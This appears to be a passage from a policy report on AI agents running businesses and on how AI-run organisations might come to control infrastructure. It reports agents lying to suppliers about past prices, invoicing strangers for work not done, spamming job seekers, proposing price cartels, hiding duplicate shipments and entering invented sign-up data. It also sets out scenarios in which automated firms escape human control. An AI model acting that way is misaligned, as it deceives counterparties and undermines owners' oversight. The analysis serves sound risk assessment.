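The most recent trial is also one of the hardest. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave three leading models five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and let them choose what to sell. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card, online payments, web hosting and email. The agents had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. They were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them, or to sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. People were not supposed to help.

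| Model | Sales in 77 hours | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, before counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Fable found real demand for same-day funeral programmes and for energy-code reports sold to builders, but it spent heavily to make those sales. The funeral business made two sales worth $338 in total and lost $503, so it must have spent about $840.

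Three days is too short to judge a new company, and most human founders would also have lost money by then. No human team took part for comparison. The advertising figures are more informative. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical human-run business. Its five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,711. At a 4% rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to break even if filling the extra orders cost nothing. Fable's losses therefore seem to come mostly from persuading too few visitors to buy, and better models or a few weeks of adjustments might close that gap.

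An earlier trial with looser rules went much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each, with instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, though the researchers cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and bombarded them with messages. The experiment cost nearly $3,200, of which about $2,800 was spent on running the models. Andon Labs' agents behaved better in December, but they were different models and had a rule against approaching strangers, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the models.

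Buying a working business avoids the hardest part, finding the first customers. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, has bought three small online businesses and uses a network of agents called Steve to run them. According to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), one has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another is about 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. These are Skyfall's own figures, and they cover revenue rather than profit. A human owner also sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Buying existing businesses is still the most important route for infrastructure, because almost every valuable asset there already has customers and trained staff.

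### How these businesses go wrong

The earliest agents were often confused. In a simulation in late 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.5 concluded that somebody had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. In 2025, Claudius claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. The 2026 models seldom seem to make mistakes this strange.

AI agents also seem to have become harder to talk into losses, judging by the vending machines they run that now make money. But profit is only indirect evidence, because a machine can make money overall while losing it on customers who argue for discounts. An owner can test this more directly by having someone ask the agent for an unjustified discount every week and recording how often it agrees.

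Forgetfulness and inactivity have lasted longer. Luna lost track of its own policy in August 2026, and Pandey notes that agents still struggle to act without a direct prompt. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, one model chose to sleep for more than 40 of the 72 hours. Groups of agents can also stall. Two of Skyfall's agents kept passing the same website update back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to do it. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. These faults are fairly easy to spot in activity logs, where they appear as long gaps or repeated actions.

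Deceit is more worrying, because it can improve the business's financial results. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its recorded reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this test, Claude Opus 5.5 lied repeatedly to simulated suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another it was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The competing supplier matched the false price.

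The trend in collusion is more encouraging. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games in which it ran vending machines alongside competitors, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. The cartels were also not very reliable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

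Some models have shown other faults that their predecessors did not have. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes and refused most refunds. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the simulation without ever lying, so dishonesty is not necessary for success. In the December trial with real businesses, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do so.

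An owner who switches models to save money might therefore replace an honest manager with a dishonest one and see no difference in the profits. GPT-6 Sol earns 93% as much as Astra and costs $104 to run for a simulated year, compared with Astra's $810, so owners have an obvious reason to switch. Someone can catch the lies by comparing the agent's emails with its invoices, and its stock records with its suppliers' statements, but a company that hands over its purchasing may no longer have anyone doing that.

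### From a shop to a pumping station

Suppose a city is considering letting an AI agent manage a pumping station that keeps a low-lying district dry. The agent has run a vending machine for six simulated years without a serious failure, and its supplier offers this as evidence of reliability.

Six years without a serious failure is weak evidence that such failures are rare. An agent with a 39% chance of a serious failure each year would still get through six years without one about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To be similarly confident that the annual chance is below 1%, the city would need about 300 years without a failure. Simulating 300 years would cost only about $31,000 at GPT-6 Sol's price, but it would help only if the simulation included the right disasters, such as a blocked intake during a storm when the backup generator also fails to start. Vending-Bench includes problems suited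 to a vending business, such as bankrupt suppliers and angry customers, rather than to infrastructure.

The scoring also suits infrastructure poorly. Vending-Bench tells the agent that only its bank balance after one year counts. A manager who ran the pumping station by that measure would skip maintenance, since most of the savings would come within the year and most of the breakdowns later. Infrastructure contracts can last decades, but none of the trials lasted even one real year. An agent with different instructions might maintain the pumps well, but the trials don't show whether it would.

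Regulation and safety duties change which faults matter. Astra lost sales in December because it was reluctant to act, and a regulator might welcome some of that caution. But doing nothing at the pumping station during a flood would be dangerous. Luna's trouble acting without a prompt would be more serious there than its preference for candles, because nobody may be awake to prompt it when the water rises. Lying would also have worse consequences. An agent that invents a price history to save 35 cents on a soda might invent an inspection record to avoid a fine. This is only an inference from simulated bargaining, and people often exaggerate when they bargain too, but a regulator would be unwise to wait for a real case before checking the records.

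Running a pumping station would be easier than running a boutique in some ways. The station has one customer, a known purpose and written procedures, so the agent would not have to guess what strangers will want. Fixed-rule software already does much of the routine control at such sites. The agent would not need to be a good engineer, because it could hire a competent contractor to operate the pumps, and Luna has shown that an agent can at least recruit people. But it would need the judgement to choose a good contractor and notice when the work is poor. So far, it has mostly been people who caught the agents' mistakes, as Mona's baristas did with the eggs.

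### How fast this could change

The argument for expecting rapid improvement rests on large gains over a short period. In late 2024, agents struggled to carry out several actions in a row. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline on the original Vending-Bench, and real AI-run vending machines became profitable by the end of that year. On the current version of the benchmark, the best score has risen by about $822 a month, and Grok models' scores rose from $35 to $10,537 over four model versions. Cheaper models follow soon after, and Andon Labs calculates that Chinese models trail Western ones by about 111 days. The company expects its shop and café to become profitable eventually, and says that each better model has noticeably improved how they run.

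If the best score in the simulation keeps rising by $822 a month, it will take almost five years to get from $15,515 to the $63,000 that a strong human strategy is estimated to earn. That may well be too pessimistic, given how quickly AI has advanced in other fields. But models that are better overall have not always been better managers. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came 12th. Progress has also been slower outside the simulations, where rent, wages and real customers make mistakes expensive.

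The most likely next step is an agent running a small online business that covers all its costs, including the cost of running the model. Fable was already fairly close in December, and an agent could plausibly get there within a year or so. Running a physical business without a company like Andon Labs behind it looks further off, and running infrastructure safely is further still. However, owners may give agents these jobs before the agents can do them well, since an owner who wants to save money only has to believe that the agent is good enough.

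## Weighing why firms would hand control to AI

The fifth condition is that the organisation buys key assets or that the owners of those assets entrust them to it. Buying them would take far more money than AI agents have earned so far. An existing company could more easily put an agent in charge of assets it already owns, one decision at a time, whenever an agent looked cheaper than a manager. By late 2026 many large companies let agents make some important decisions, but surveys don't show that these companies are handing over general management.

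### What an owner gains

The most obvious gain is lower management costs. A company with forty sites pays forty site managers, and people to supervise them, largely to collect information, make routine choices and check that staff have carried them out. If an agent does most of this, the company pays for computing instead of salaries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that employers of people also face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. Part of the saving therefore comes from the law rather than better management, and a government could remove that part.

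Speed matters most where prices or conditions change quickly. If an agent makes a decision in one minute but a person takes four hours to approve it, the company still takes over four hours to act. To get the full benefit of the agent's speed, the company has to remove the approval step that keeps a person in charge.

A company can also copy a good agent. A human manager takes years to train and can usually run only one site, but an agent that runs one site well can run forty for little more than the cost of computing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that a company can also pass improvements in one agent to all the others. But copies share their faults, so all forty might misjudge an unusual storm in the same way on the same night, whereas forty people would probably make different mistakes. Hadfield and Koh compare this with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated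 trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

Rivals can push a reluctant company into delegating. Once a competitor has cut its costs and prices by delegating, a company that keeps its managers has to match those prices with higher costs. Its directors may conclude that they have no choice, even if they distrust agents. Delegation also becomes harder to reverse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a "missing junior loop", in which companies automate entry-level work and so stop training the people who could later have checked the agents.

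### When delegation pays

Saltmarsh Cold Storage, an invented company, keeps food and medicines in refrigerated warehouses. Its managers cost $7 million a year and an agent would cost $1.5 million, so delegation saves $5.5 million. The agent also adds some yearly probability, p, of a failure that the managers would have prevented, such as a large ammonia leak that causes $50 million of damage. If the owner has to pay for all the damage, delegation pays when the expected cost is less than the saving:

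p × $50 million < $5.5 million, so p < 11%

Saltmarsh has one shareholder, whose stake is worth $10 million. Limited liability caps her loss at that amount:

p × $10 million < $5.5 million, so p < 55%

| Added yearly probability of failure | Expected damage | Part that falls on the owner | Part that falls on others | Owner's net gain | Net gain for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5m | $0.5m | $2.0m | $5.0m | $3.0m |
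| 11% | $5.5m | $1.1m | $4.4m | $4.4m | $0 |
| 30% | $15.0m | $3.0m | $12.0m | $2.5m | −$9.5m |
| 55% | $27.5m | $5.5m | $22.0m | $0 | −$22.0m |

Between 11% and 55%, the shareholder gains by delegating, but the neighbours, customers and creditors lose more than she gains. Human managers can exploit limited liability in the same way. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, argues that company law already struggles with this problem and that giving AI similar protection would make it worse.

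The cap also weakens the reason to supervise the agent. Suppose the added risk is 20% and spending $3 million a year on human checks would reduce it to 5%. The checks would prevent $7.5 million of expected damage a year, so an owner with full liability would pay for them. Saltmarsh's shareholder would save only $1.5 million of her own money, so she would skip them.

Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of choice to become more common. Their model compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing improves, with the cost of checking the result, which depends on scarce human time. As the gap widens, companies can profit from using agents that nobody has properly checked, while other people bear much of the risk. Having one AI check another is cheaper, but it can create false confidence if both miss the same errors.

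Competition can make the shareholder more reckless. Suppose that Saltmarsh earns $3 million a year until its rivals delegate, and that matching their prices then costs it $4 million a year. It now loses $1 million a year with its managers but would earn $4.5 million with the agent, a difference of $5.5 million. If she waits until losses have reduced her stake to $5 million, a year's saving exceeds everything she has left to lose, so delegating for that year would leave her better off even if a failure were certain.

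These calculations leave out factors that would make a real owner more careful. She would lose the company's future profits, lenders might demand a personal guarantee, and a regulator might withdraw the company's licence. Nobody would know p precisely, either. Compulsory insurance could correct the incentive. An insurer that covered the other $40 million and priced the risk accurately would charge p × $40 million, which would bring the threshold back to 11%. But a new agent is difficult to price because it has no long record of claims. The company's ability to pay for a disaster is therefore as important to an assessor as the agent's skill.

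### Why a state might encourage it

States that register companies earn money from them, whoever or whatever runs them. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, reports that more than 2 million companies have their legal home in Delaware. They pay more than $2 billion in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue, or very roughly $1,000 each. Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, said a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". If 100,000 artificial intelligence companies (AICs) registered and each paid the average, Delaware would collect another $100 million. One person could plausibly set up hundreds of them, since none would need a human manager.

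The main attraction for owners would be the liability shield, which also tempts Saltmarsh's shareholder. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who led the drafting of Delaware's bill, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join to test an autonomous business with that protection. Asked whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled and said "fair enough", but did not believe a company would do that in the real world.

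Delaware would collect its fees even if the company's warehouses, and the people living near them, were in another state. It has some reason to be careful, because a scandal could damage its reputation as a home for companies. A committee would also decide which applicants to admit, but one of its members would be the Secretary of State, who wants the new revenue.

### What AI changes about the size of a company

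Saltmarsh can employ its own refrigeration engineers or hire a contractor. Hiring a contractor means finding one, bargaining with it and enforcing the contract, while employees need supervision and someone to pass information between them and head office. The theory of the firm, which goes back to the economist Ronald Coase in 1937, explains a company's boundaries by comparing these costs. According to the theory, a company grows until managing one more activity itself would cost more than buying it from outside.

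Hadfield and Koh argue that many of the limits on firms' growth come from human weaknesses. People communicate slowly, know things they cannot easily explain, and may avoid work when nobody is watching. AI agents could share information almost instantly, and their designers could try to remove any incentive to shirk. If coordination becomes easy enough, Hadfield and Koh expect that a few large firms working across many industries could quite suddenly replace many specialised ones.

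Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a similar conclusion by revisiting Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. Hayek argued that useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and that nobody can gather it all in one place. In their model, a local manager who has such knowledge should also own the assets she works with, because ownership gives her a stronger incentive to use it well. AI can turn much of that knowledge into data that head office can copy, and can also process far more data than any human executive. Central ownership then produces more value whenever

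λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ measures how much more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when head office directs all the assets together, and α is the share of that effort's value that she could produce without head office. If she could produce 20% of it alone, central ownership is certain to be better once joint direction makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive, and it can be better below that level too.

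The model explains why control might move from local managers to head office, but not who should be in charge there. Hadfield and Koh describe a rule from another model that the final decision should go to whoever has the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced. At present this will usually be a person, but it could be an AI agent if agents improve. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI working alone did better than people and AI together, so adding a human reviewer does not always improve the result.

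AI also makes it cheaper for firms to buy from outside suppliers, since agents can find them and compare prices at almost no cost. Catalini and colleagues expect one person with agents to be able to work at the scale of a traditional start-up. AI could therefore create more small companies as well as make large ones bigger. Having many small companies would do little to protect infrastructure if, for example, a hundred small warehouse owners all hired the same AI operator.

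### Three accounts of where this leads

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. A fund run by another algorithm buys its shares, and its customers become trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change makes sense to someone who wants more profit, but the company ends up serving no human purpose.

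This story assumes that software can outperform people in every role, that companies always take the more profitable option, and that automated companies can survive by selling to each other. Alexander doubts the last assumption. The first companies in any chain must sell to people, or to companies that do, and he suspects that tracing shares back through every fund will always lead to a human owner. Two companies could form a closed loop, with one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to mine steel, but nobody has a reason to pay for such a loop.

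Alexander thinks people could lose control by accident if each company in a long chain served the next one slightly badly. As an invented example, if each link preserved 99% of what people originally wanted, only 37% would be left after 100 links (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). He calls his essay speculative and does not expect this future, because he thinks superintelligent AI would probably arrive before such an economy could develop.

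Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gives rivalry a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story of a "production web", companies buy software that advises managers and soon let it replace the managers, while companies that refuse fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade mainly with each other, using digital currencies because banks are too slow. This leaves regulators with few records to audit. The companies also produce so many cheap goods that any harm they do is hard to prove in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies' facilities and cannot stop the companies.

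Critch tells the story several times, changing who takes each step. In one version, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries follow or lose importance. These countries have the same incentive as Delaware, on a larger scale. In another version, a fictional currency company publishes free bargaining software for DAOs. Dozens of DAOs are running by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One of them later buys controlling shares in many large property companies. The timetable is fictional, and Critch takes no position on how fast such events could happen. He repeats the story to show that competitive pressure can lead to the same result by different routes, so shutting down one company or DAO may only make room for another.

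The weak point is the automated companies' goals. If each company's AI really works for the shareholders, it should tell them what is going wrong and spend the profits as they wish. Critch answers that boards would give up this control themselves. A board that meets its AI chief executive every week would be slower than rivals that don't, so it would tell the AI to check in less often, even while wishing that every company would slow down. That is plausible for Saltmarsh, but it depends on companies being unable to agree on limits and governments failing to impose them.

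*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people's work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for more than a century about 60% of output went to workers. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. They can no longer strike effectively, and harmful industries no longer have trouble recruiting. Meanwhile, AI systems decide more of what companies buy, build and invest in.

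Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through shares or government payments, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Both outcomes could occur without an AI that seeks power, but they depend on AI replacing most human work, a much larger change than having agents run a few warehouses.

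### Whether people could take control back

Even if AI did all the work, people would still own the companies. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems did earn large incomes, governments could tax those incomes at more than 50%. Human customers would still determine what sells. A gradual process would also give people time to notice problems and respond, with AI to help them.

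Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people rather than pass entirely to AI. If developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want, he guesses that humans losing all control is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

*Also very rough response*, a reply from the paper's side, questions how safe ownership is. Investors may struggle to own a share of everything in a radically changing economy, since the most valuable new companies may not be in any fund they can buy. Property rights also look more stable to people in the US or Britain than history suggests they are. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence voters and governments. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its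 citizens.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is closer to Davidson and asks who controls the people who control the AI. In his worst case, AI companies absorb much of the energy and logistics industries and can harm a country or a rival firm by denying it access to essential software. Losing that access would be just as serious for a port authority whether an AI or a small group of executives gave the order, although a court could at least identify and question the executives.

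Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People form movements, oppose technologies they fear and sometimes reverse a trend, so he thinks a slide towards disaster without serious resistance is unlikely. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about a particular company, because opposition usually grows after people have noticed the harm.

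*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes human-owned companies run by AI, answers the disempowerment objection more directly. It argues that AI will produce large profits under any legal system, that these have to go to somebody, and that governments could redistribute them, especially to people who have lost their jobs. The paper also doubts that control by such companies would be worse than control by AI systems operating without them.

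An owner's power to take back control is worth less if she cannot use it. Saltmarsh's shareholder can dismiss the agent at any time, but if the managers left three years ago, she has to hire and train new ones while food and medicines wait in the warehouses. She also has to notice that something is wrong from reports that the agent probably wrote. If she keeps a few experienced managers, she gives up part of the $5.5 million but can still take back control.

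### How much authority companies delegate

Results from 2026 surveys vary widely, partly because the questions differ. The largest figure for AI agents with real authority comes from a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

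PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports very different findings. Every wholesaler in its survey, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not act. These businesses handle physical goods and buildings, so they are closer to infrastructure than a software company is. Their caution may be a better guide to what a port or water company would do, though the survey dates from July.

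Two other large surveys suggest that companies let agents act before they are happy with the controls. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. In *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026), 48% of 1,667 executives said that agents act across workflows, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action.

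Companies' trust in AI agents can also fall. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) describes surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% allowed some changes to live software with automated checks but no human review, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect different respondents, but if it is real, it is the kind of resistance that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out.

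None of these figures shows that companies have an AI general manager. An agent that approves a large customer's credit may be making a material decision while people still run everything else. HFS Research surveyed 505 decision-makers at very large companies and found that companies were putting agents into daily work but leaving decision rights mostly unchanged. On the scale from adviser to sole charge, this looks like scattered use of grade 4, within limits that people set, rather than grade 5.

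Executives expect agents to gain authority. In a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG (2025), 35% of companies had begun using agents and another 44% planned to do so soon. The number of respondents who expected AI to have greater decision-making authority within three years was 250% higher. EY, IBM and BCG sell AI services, so they benefit if executives feel they are falling behind.

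### What holds companies back

The most obvious reason for caution is that AI agents make mistakes. EY reports that 99% of the organisations in its survey had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required somebody to step in or repair the result. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents to a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, were worried about agents' accuracy and security. Better agents would reduce this concern, and AI's performance as a manager in tests so far has improved quickly, though unevenly.

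Liability may be a more lasting limit. *Bounded Autonomy*, research by the software review site G2, finds that risk and liability are the main limit on autonomy for 54% of teams, and that 77% require human approval for sensitive work. Wider insurance would loosen this limit. Catalini and colleagues expect a market for companies that guarantee the results of agents' work, which they call "liability-as-a-service". If these guarantors price the risk well, they will discourage the dangerous delegation that Saltmarsh's shareholder finds attractive, but underpricing it will remove one of the main reasons for caution.

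The law also keeps people formally in charge of many companies. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, so a corporation cannot give its board seats to an AI agent. An LLC avoids this obstacle. Under the Australian law that Blycha and colleagues quote, a company's officers include anyone who takes part in its decisions or can significantly affect its finances. An executive who lets an AI agent decide but can still overrule it may therefore remain an officer.

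Directors must also act in the company's best interests. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that choosing whether and how to use AI is part of a board's responsibility for strategy. The duty to act in the company's best interests gives directors a reason to investigate an agent before relying on it, but it can also encourage them to delegate. Where the law treats the company's interests as its shareholders' interests, a board may fulfil this duty by replacing expensive managers with cheaper software. The paper also notes that enforcement is rare. Directors' duties therefore do more to slow careless boards than to prevent a well-documented decision to delegate.

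### What a DAO adds

A company can get nearly all these benefits without a blockchain. A DAO mostly adds independence from banks and directors, and the option of selling tokens to raise money. The founder can also give up the power to change the rules, which may reassure customers who don't trust her.

Alexander's example is an automated ride-sharing service. A programmer writes an app that takes bitcoin, keeps a small part of each fare and offers that money to anyone who supplies computing power. The authorities could arrest the programmer, but the service would carry on as long as drivers, passengers and suppliers of computing power wanted it. This is attractive to someone who expects a ban, but Saltmarsh, whose warehouses cannot move, would get much less from it.

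Most firms have good reasons to prefer a company to a DAO. A DAO without a legal wrapper could deprive Saltmarsh's owner of the limited liability that makes risky delegation profitable. If a court treated the token holders as partners, a wealthy holder might have to pay the whole $50 million, and her threshold would fall from 55% back to 11%. A wrapper can restore her protection, but it also brings back registration and some of the controls that DAOs are meant to avoid. Voting on a public blockchain could also reveal plans to competitors, a hostile buyer could acquire the votes, and nobody could reverse a mistaken payment.

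An AI-run owner of a warehouse or pumping station is therefore most likely to be an ordinary company. A DAO makes more sense for a business that is entirely digital, needs to serve strangers in many countries, or is meant to be hard to stop. An assessor who finds that an AI-run DAO controls physical infrastructure should ask which of these reasons applies.

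## Judging whether its assets and contracts amount to control over infrastructure

An assessor has to ask what an organisation's assets and contracts let it do to other people, because an organisation can own physical assets that nobody else depends on. Infrastructure means facilities and networks that many activities rely on and cannot quickly replace, such as power grids, ports, water systems, phone networks and large data centres. Economic control over infrastructure is the power to decide who uses it, at what price, and whether anyone can use it at all.

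By that standard, DAOs and other organisations funded by tokens control almost no infrastructure today. Networks that issue tokens to fund physical equipment earned about $72 million in 2025, and a single large gas-fired power station can cost more than twenty times that. Control through operating contracts or software takes far less money, and some companies already have power over essential services they don't own.

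An assessor can start by comparing how long users could manage without the asset with how long it would take to replace it or its operator. Quayside's customers could probably rent other servers within a day. A low-lying district might flood within hours if its pumping station stopped in a storm, and new pumps could take a year to arrive. Whoever can switch off those pumps has power over the district that Quayside lacks over its customers, even if Quayside's equipment cost more.

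### Four routes to control

An owner can normally choose an asset's operator, set the operator's budget, and sell or close the asset. Ownership becomes control over infrastructure when the owner can withhold something that customers cannot get elsewhere, which competition authorities try to prevent. Venna (2026), in *Constellation concludes natural gas-fired power plants sale*, reports that Constellation Energy had to sell about 4.4 gigawatts of mostly gas-fired plants because it had taken over Calpine, another power producer.

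An owner can also have less control than its stake suggests. In 2018 the energy company Sempra bought a group whose main asset was about 80% of Oncor, the largest grid company in Texas. Rules that protect Oncor from its parent let Sempra choose only a minority of Oncor's directors.

Lenders can also influence a borrower's decisions, because loan agreements often stop it from selling assets, taking on more debt or paying dividends without their consent. A lender has control when the borrower needs its approval for ordinary spending, or is so close to default that the lender could take the asset. For example, investors bought Energy Future Holdings, Oncor's former parent, in 2007 for about $45 billion, mostly with borrowed money. It went bankrupt in 2014, and two years later its senior lenders became the owners of its Texas power stations through the company now called Vistra.

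An AI-run organisation could use this route by buying the loans of a struggling utility at a discount. Under American bankruptcy law, a creditor with more than a third of a class of debt can stop that class from accepting a restructuring plan. If a class totals $3 billion and trades at 40 cents on the dollar, the organisation could buy a blocking position for a little over $400 million, much less than the utility would cost.

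Under an operating contract, the owner keeps the asset and pays another organisation to run it. The operator has control if the owner could not take back the work or reassign it before customers suffered. The Long Island Power Authority, a public body in New York, owns a grid with more than a million customers, but a private company, PSEG Long Island, has run it since 2014. After the operator's outage systems failed during a storm in August 2020, the authority sued the company for $70 million. They then revised the contract to tie more of the operator's pay to its performance, and the authority later extended it.

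Most of the people who run the grid work for a subsidiary that would pass to any new operator, which gives the authority one useful protection. If an AI agent did their work, the authority would need an equivalent right to keep the agent's instructions, records and access to equipment. Without these, the next operator would have to learn the grid from the beginning.

If an operator depends on one supplier's software, the supplier can have similar power over the service without any duty to run it. In 2022 several trains in south-western Poland would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired the security research group Dragon Sector, which reported finding code that disabled trains after they had spent time at workshops run by competitors of the manufacturer, Newag. Newag denied responsibility and took legal action. The railway owned the trains but could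 not run them, whoever wrote the code. A software supplier has control if it could stop the asset or sharply raise what it charges, and the owner could not change supplier before users needed the service again.

### What token networks have in the physical world

Some blockchain projects pay people in tokens to install and run equipment such as Wi-Fi hotspots or computer processors. The industry calls these decentralised physical infrastructure networks, or DePINs. DePIN Snacks' *State of DePIN 2025*, written by an investor in the sector, puts the networks' 2025 revenue at $72 million and reports that the market value of their tokens fell from $50 billion to $10 billion during the year. It also forecasts a rebound, which is less convincing than the reported fall because the investor has an interest in the sector's recovery.

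The networks mostly don't own the equipment. Someone who buys a hotspot for Helium, a wireless network, earns tokens when it carries data and can unplug it at any time. In 2021 a Helium hotspot paid for itself in two or three weeks, almost entirely from newly created tokens. According to DePIN Snacks, it now takes six to twelve months, and nearly all the income comes from paid use. Such a network's power comes from its payment rules and the software that directs traffic. An AI agent that controlled those rules could favour some places over others, but equipment owners who disliked the change could leave.

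Helium earns far more than any other network in the group with monthly figures available. Syndica's *Deep Dive* (2026) reports $2.8 million of revenue for seven networks in April 2026, of which Helium earned $2.3 million. AT&T and T-Mobile pay Helium more than $1 million a month to carry some of their customers' traffic on its hotspots, which an average of 2.9 million phone subscribers used each day in April. If the hotspots stopped working, most of those phones would switch back to ordinary towers, and some people would have a worse signal indoors. The phone companies would lose a cheap way to carry traffic, but they could manage without it.

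The amount of data a network carries is a poor guide to its income. Dabba, which pays people to provide internet access in India, carried about 40,000 of the 44,000 terabytes that Syndica counted on three wireless networks in April. XNET, a smaller American network, carried 164 terabytes and earned $3,300 on the blockchain.

It is also unclear how much of Helium's income its token holders can direct. FalconX's *The 3 DEPIN Protocols Seeing Record Activity*, a page from a crypto broker, puts Helium's revenue at $35 million a year but says most of the revenue from its own phone service went to Nova Labs, the company behind the network. Nova Labs used some of that revenue to buy back tokens from October 2025, then announced in January 2026 that it would pause the buybacks and invest in the business instead. An AI agent with a majority of the tokens could not necessarily have made that decision.

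Helium sold its phone service to Noble Mobile in 2026. That September, Helium launched a software package for phone companies, and the group that owns Noble became a customer. Part of the software decides in real time whether a phone should connect to a particular Wi-Fi network. Noble's chief executive, Andrew Yang, said that the software provides subscriber management "without building that infrastructure ourselves". Helium no longer owns the phone business, but it supplies software that the business needs to operate. People run both companies, but an AI-run supplier could become hard to replace in the same way.

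Networks that rent out computing advertise savings of 50% to 85% per processor compared with ordinary cloud providers, according to Allen and colleagues. However, their machines usually communicate over the public internet, which is far slower than the links inside a data centre. The slower connections matter little for summarising meetings or reviewing documents, but they can cancel out much of the saving when thousands of processors work together to train a large AI model. The largest model that Allen and colleagues knew to have been trained this way had 72 billion parameters, and the report on it did not compare the cost with that of using a single data centre.

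Render, one of the computing networks, earned $221,000 in April 2026. That month it became the only blockchain payment system for Salad, which has 60,000 graphics processors. Render gained the right to handle payments but not ownership of the processors, so they should not be counted among its assets.

The gap between capacity and income is even wider in storage. Filecoin, which pays people to store data, had a capacity of about 3 exbibytes (over 3 million terabytes) in the third quarter of 2025, with 36% in use, according to ChainCatcher's *Messari releases Filecoin Q3 report* (2025). Network fees came to about $793,000 for the quarter, but 99.5% of that was penalties. *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview & Update* (Chan, 2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 customers were paying for storage on the blockchain at a rate of only $59,327 a year, up from $663 in January.

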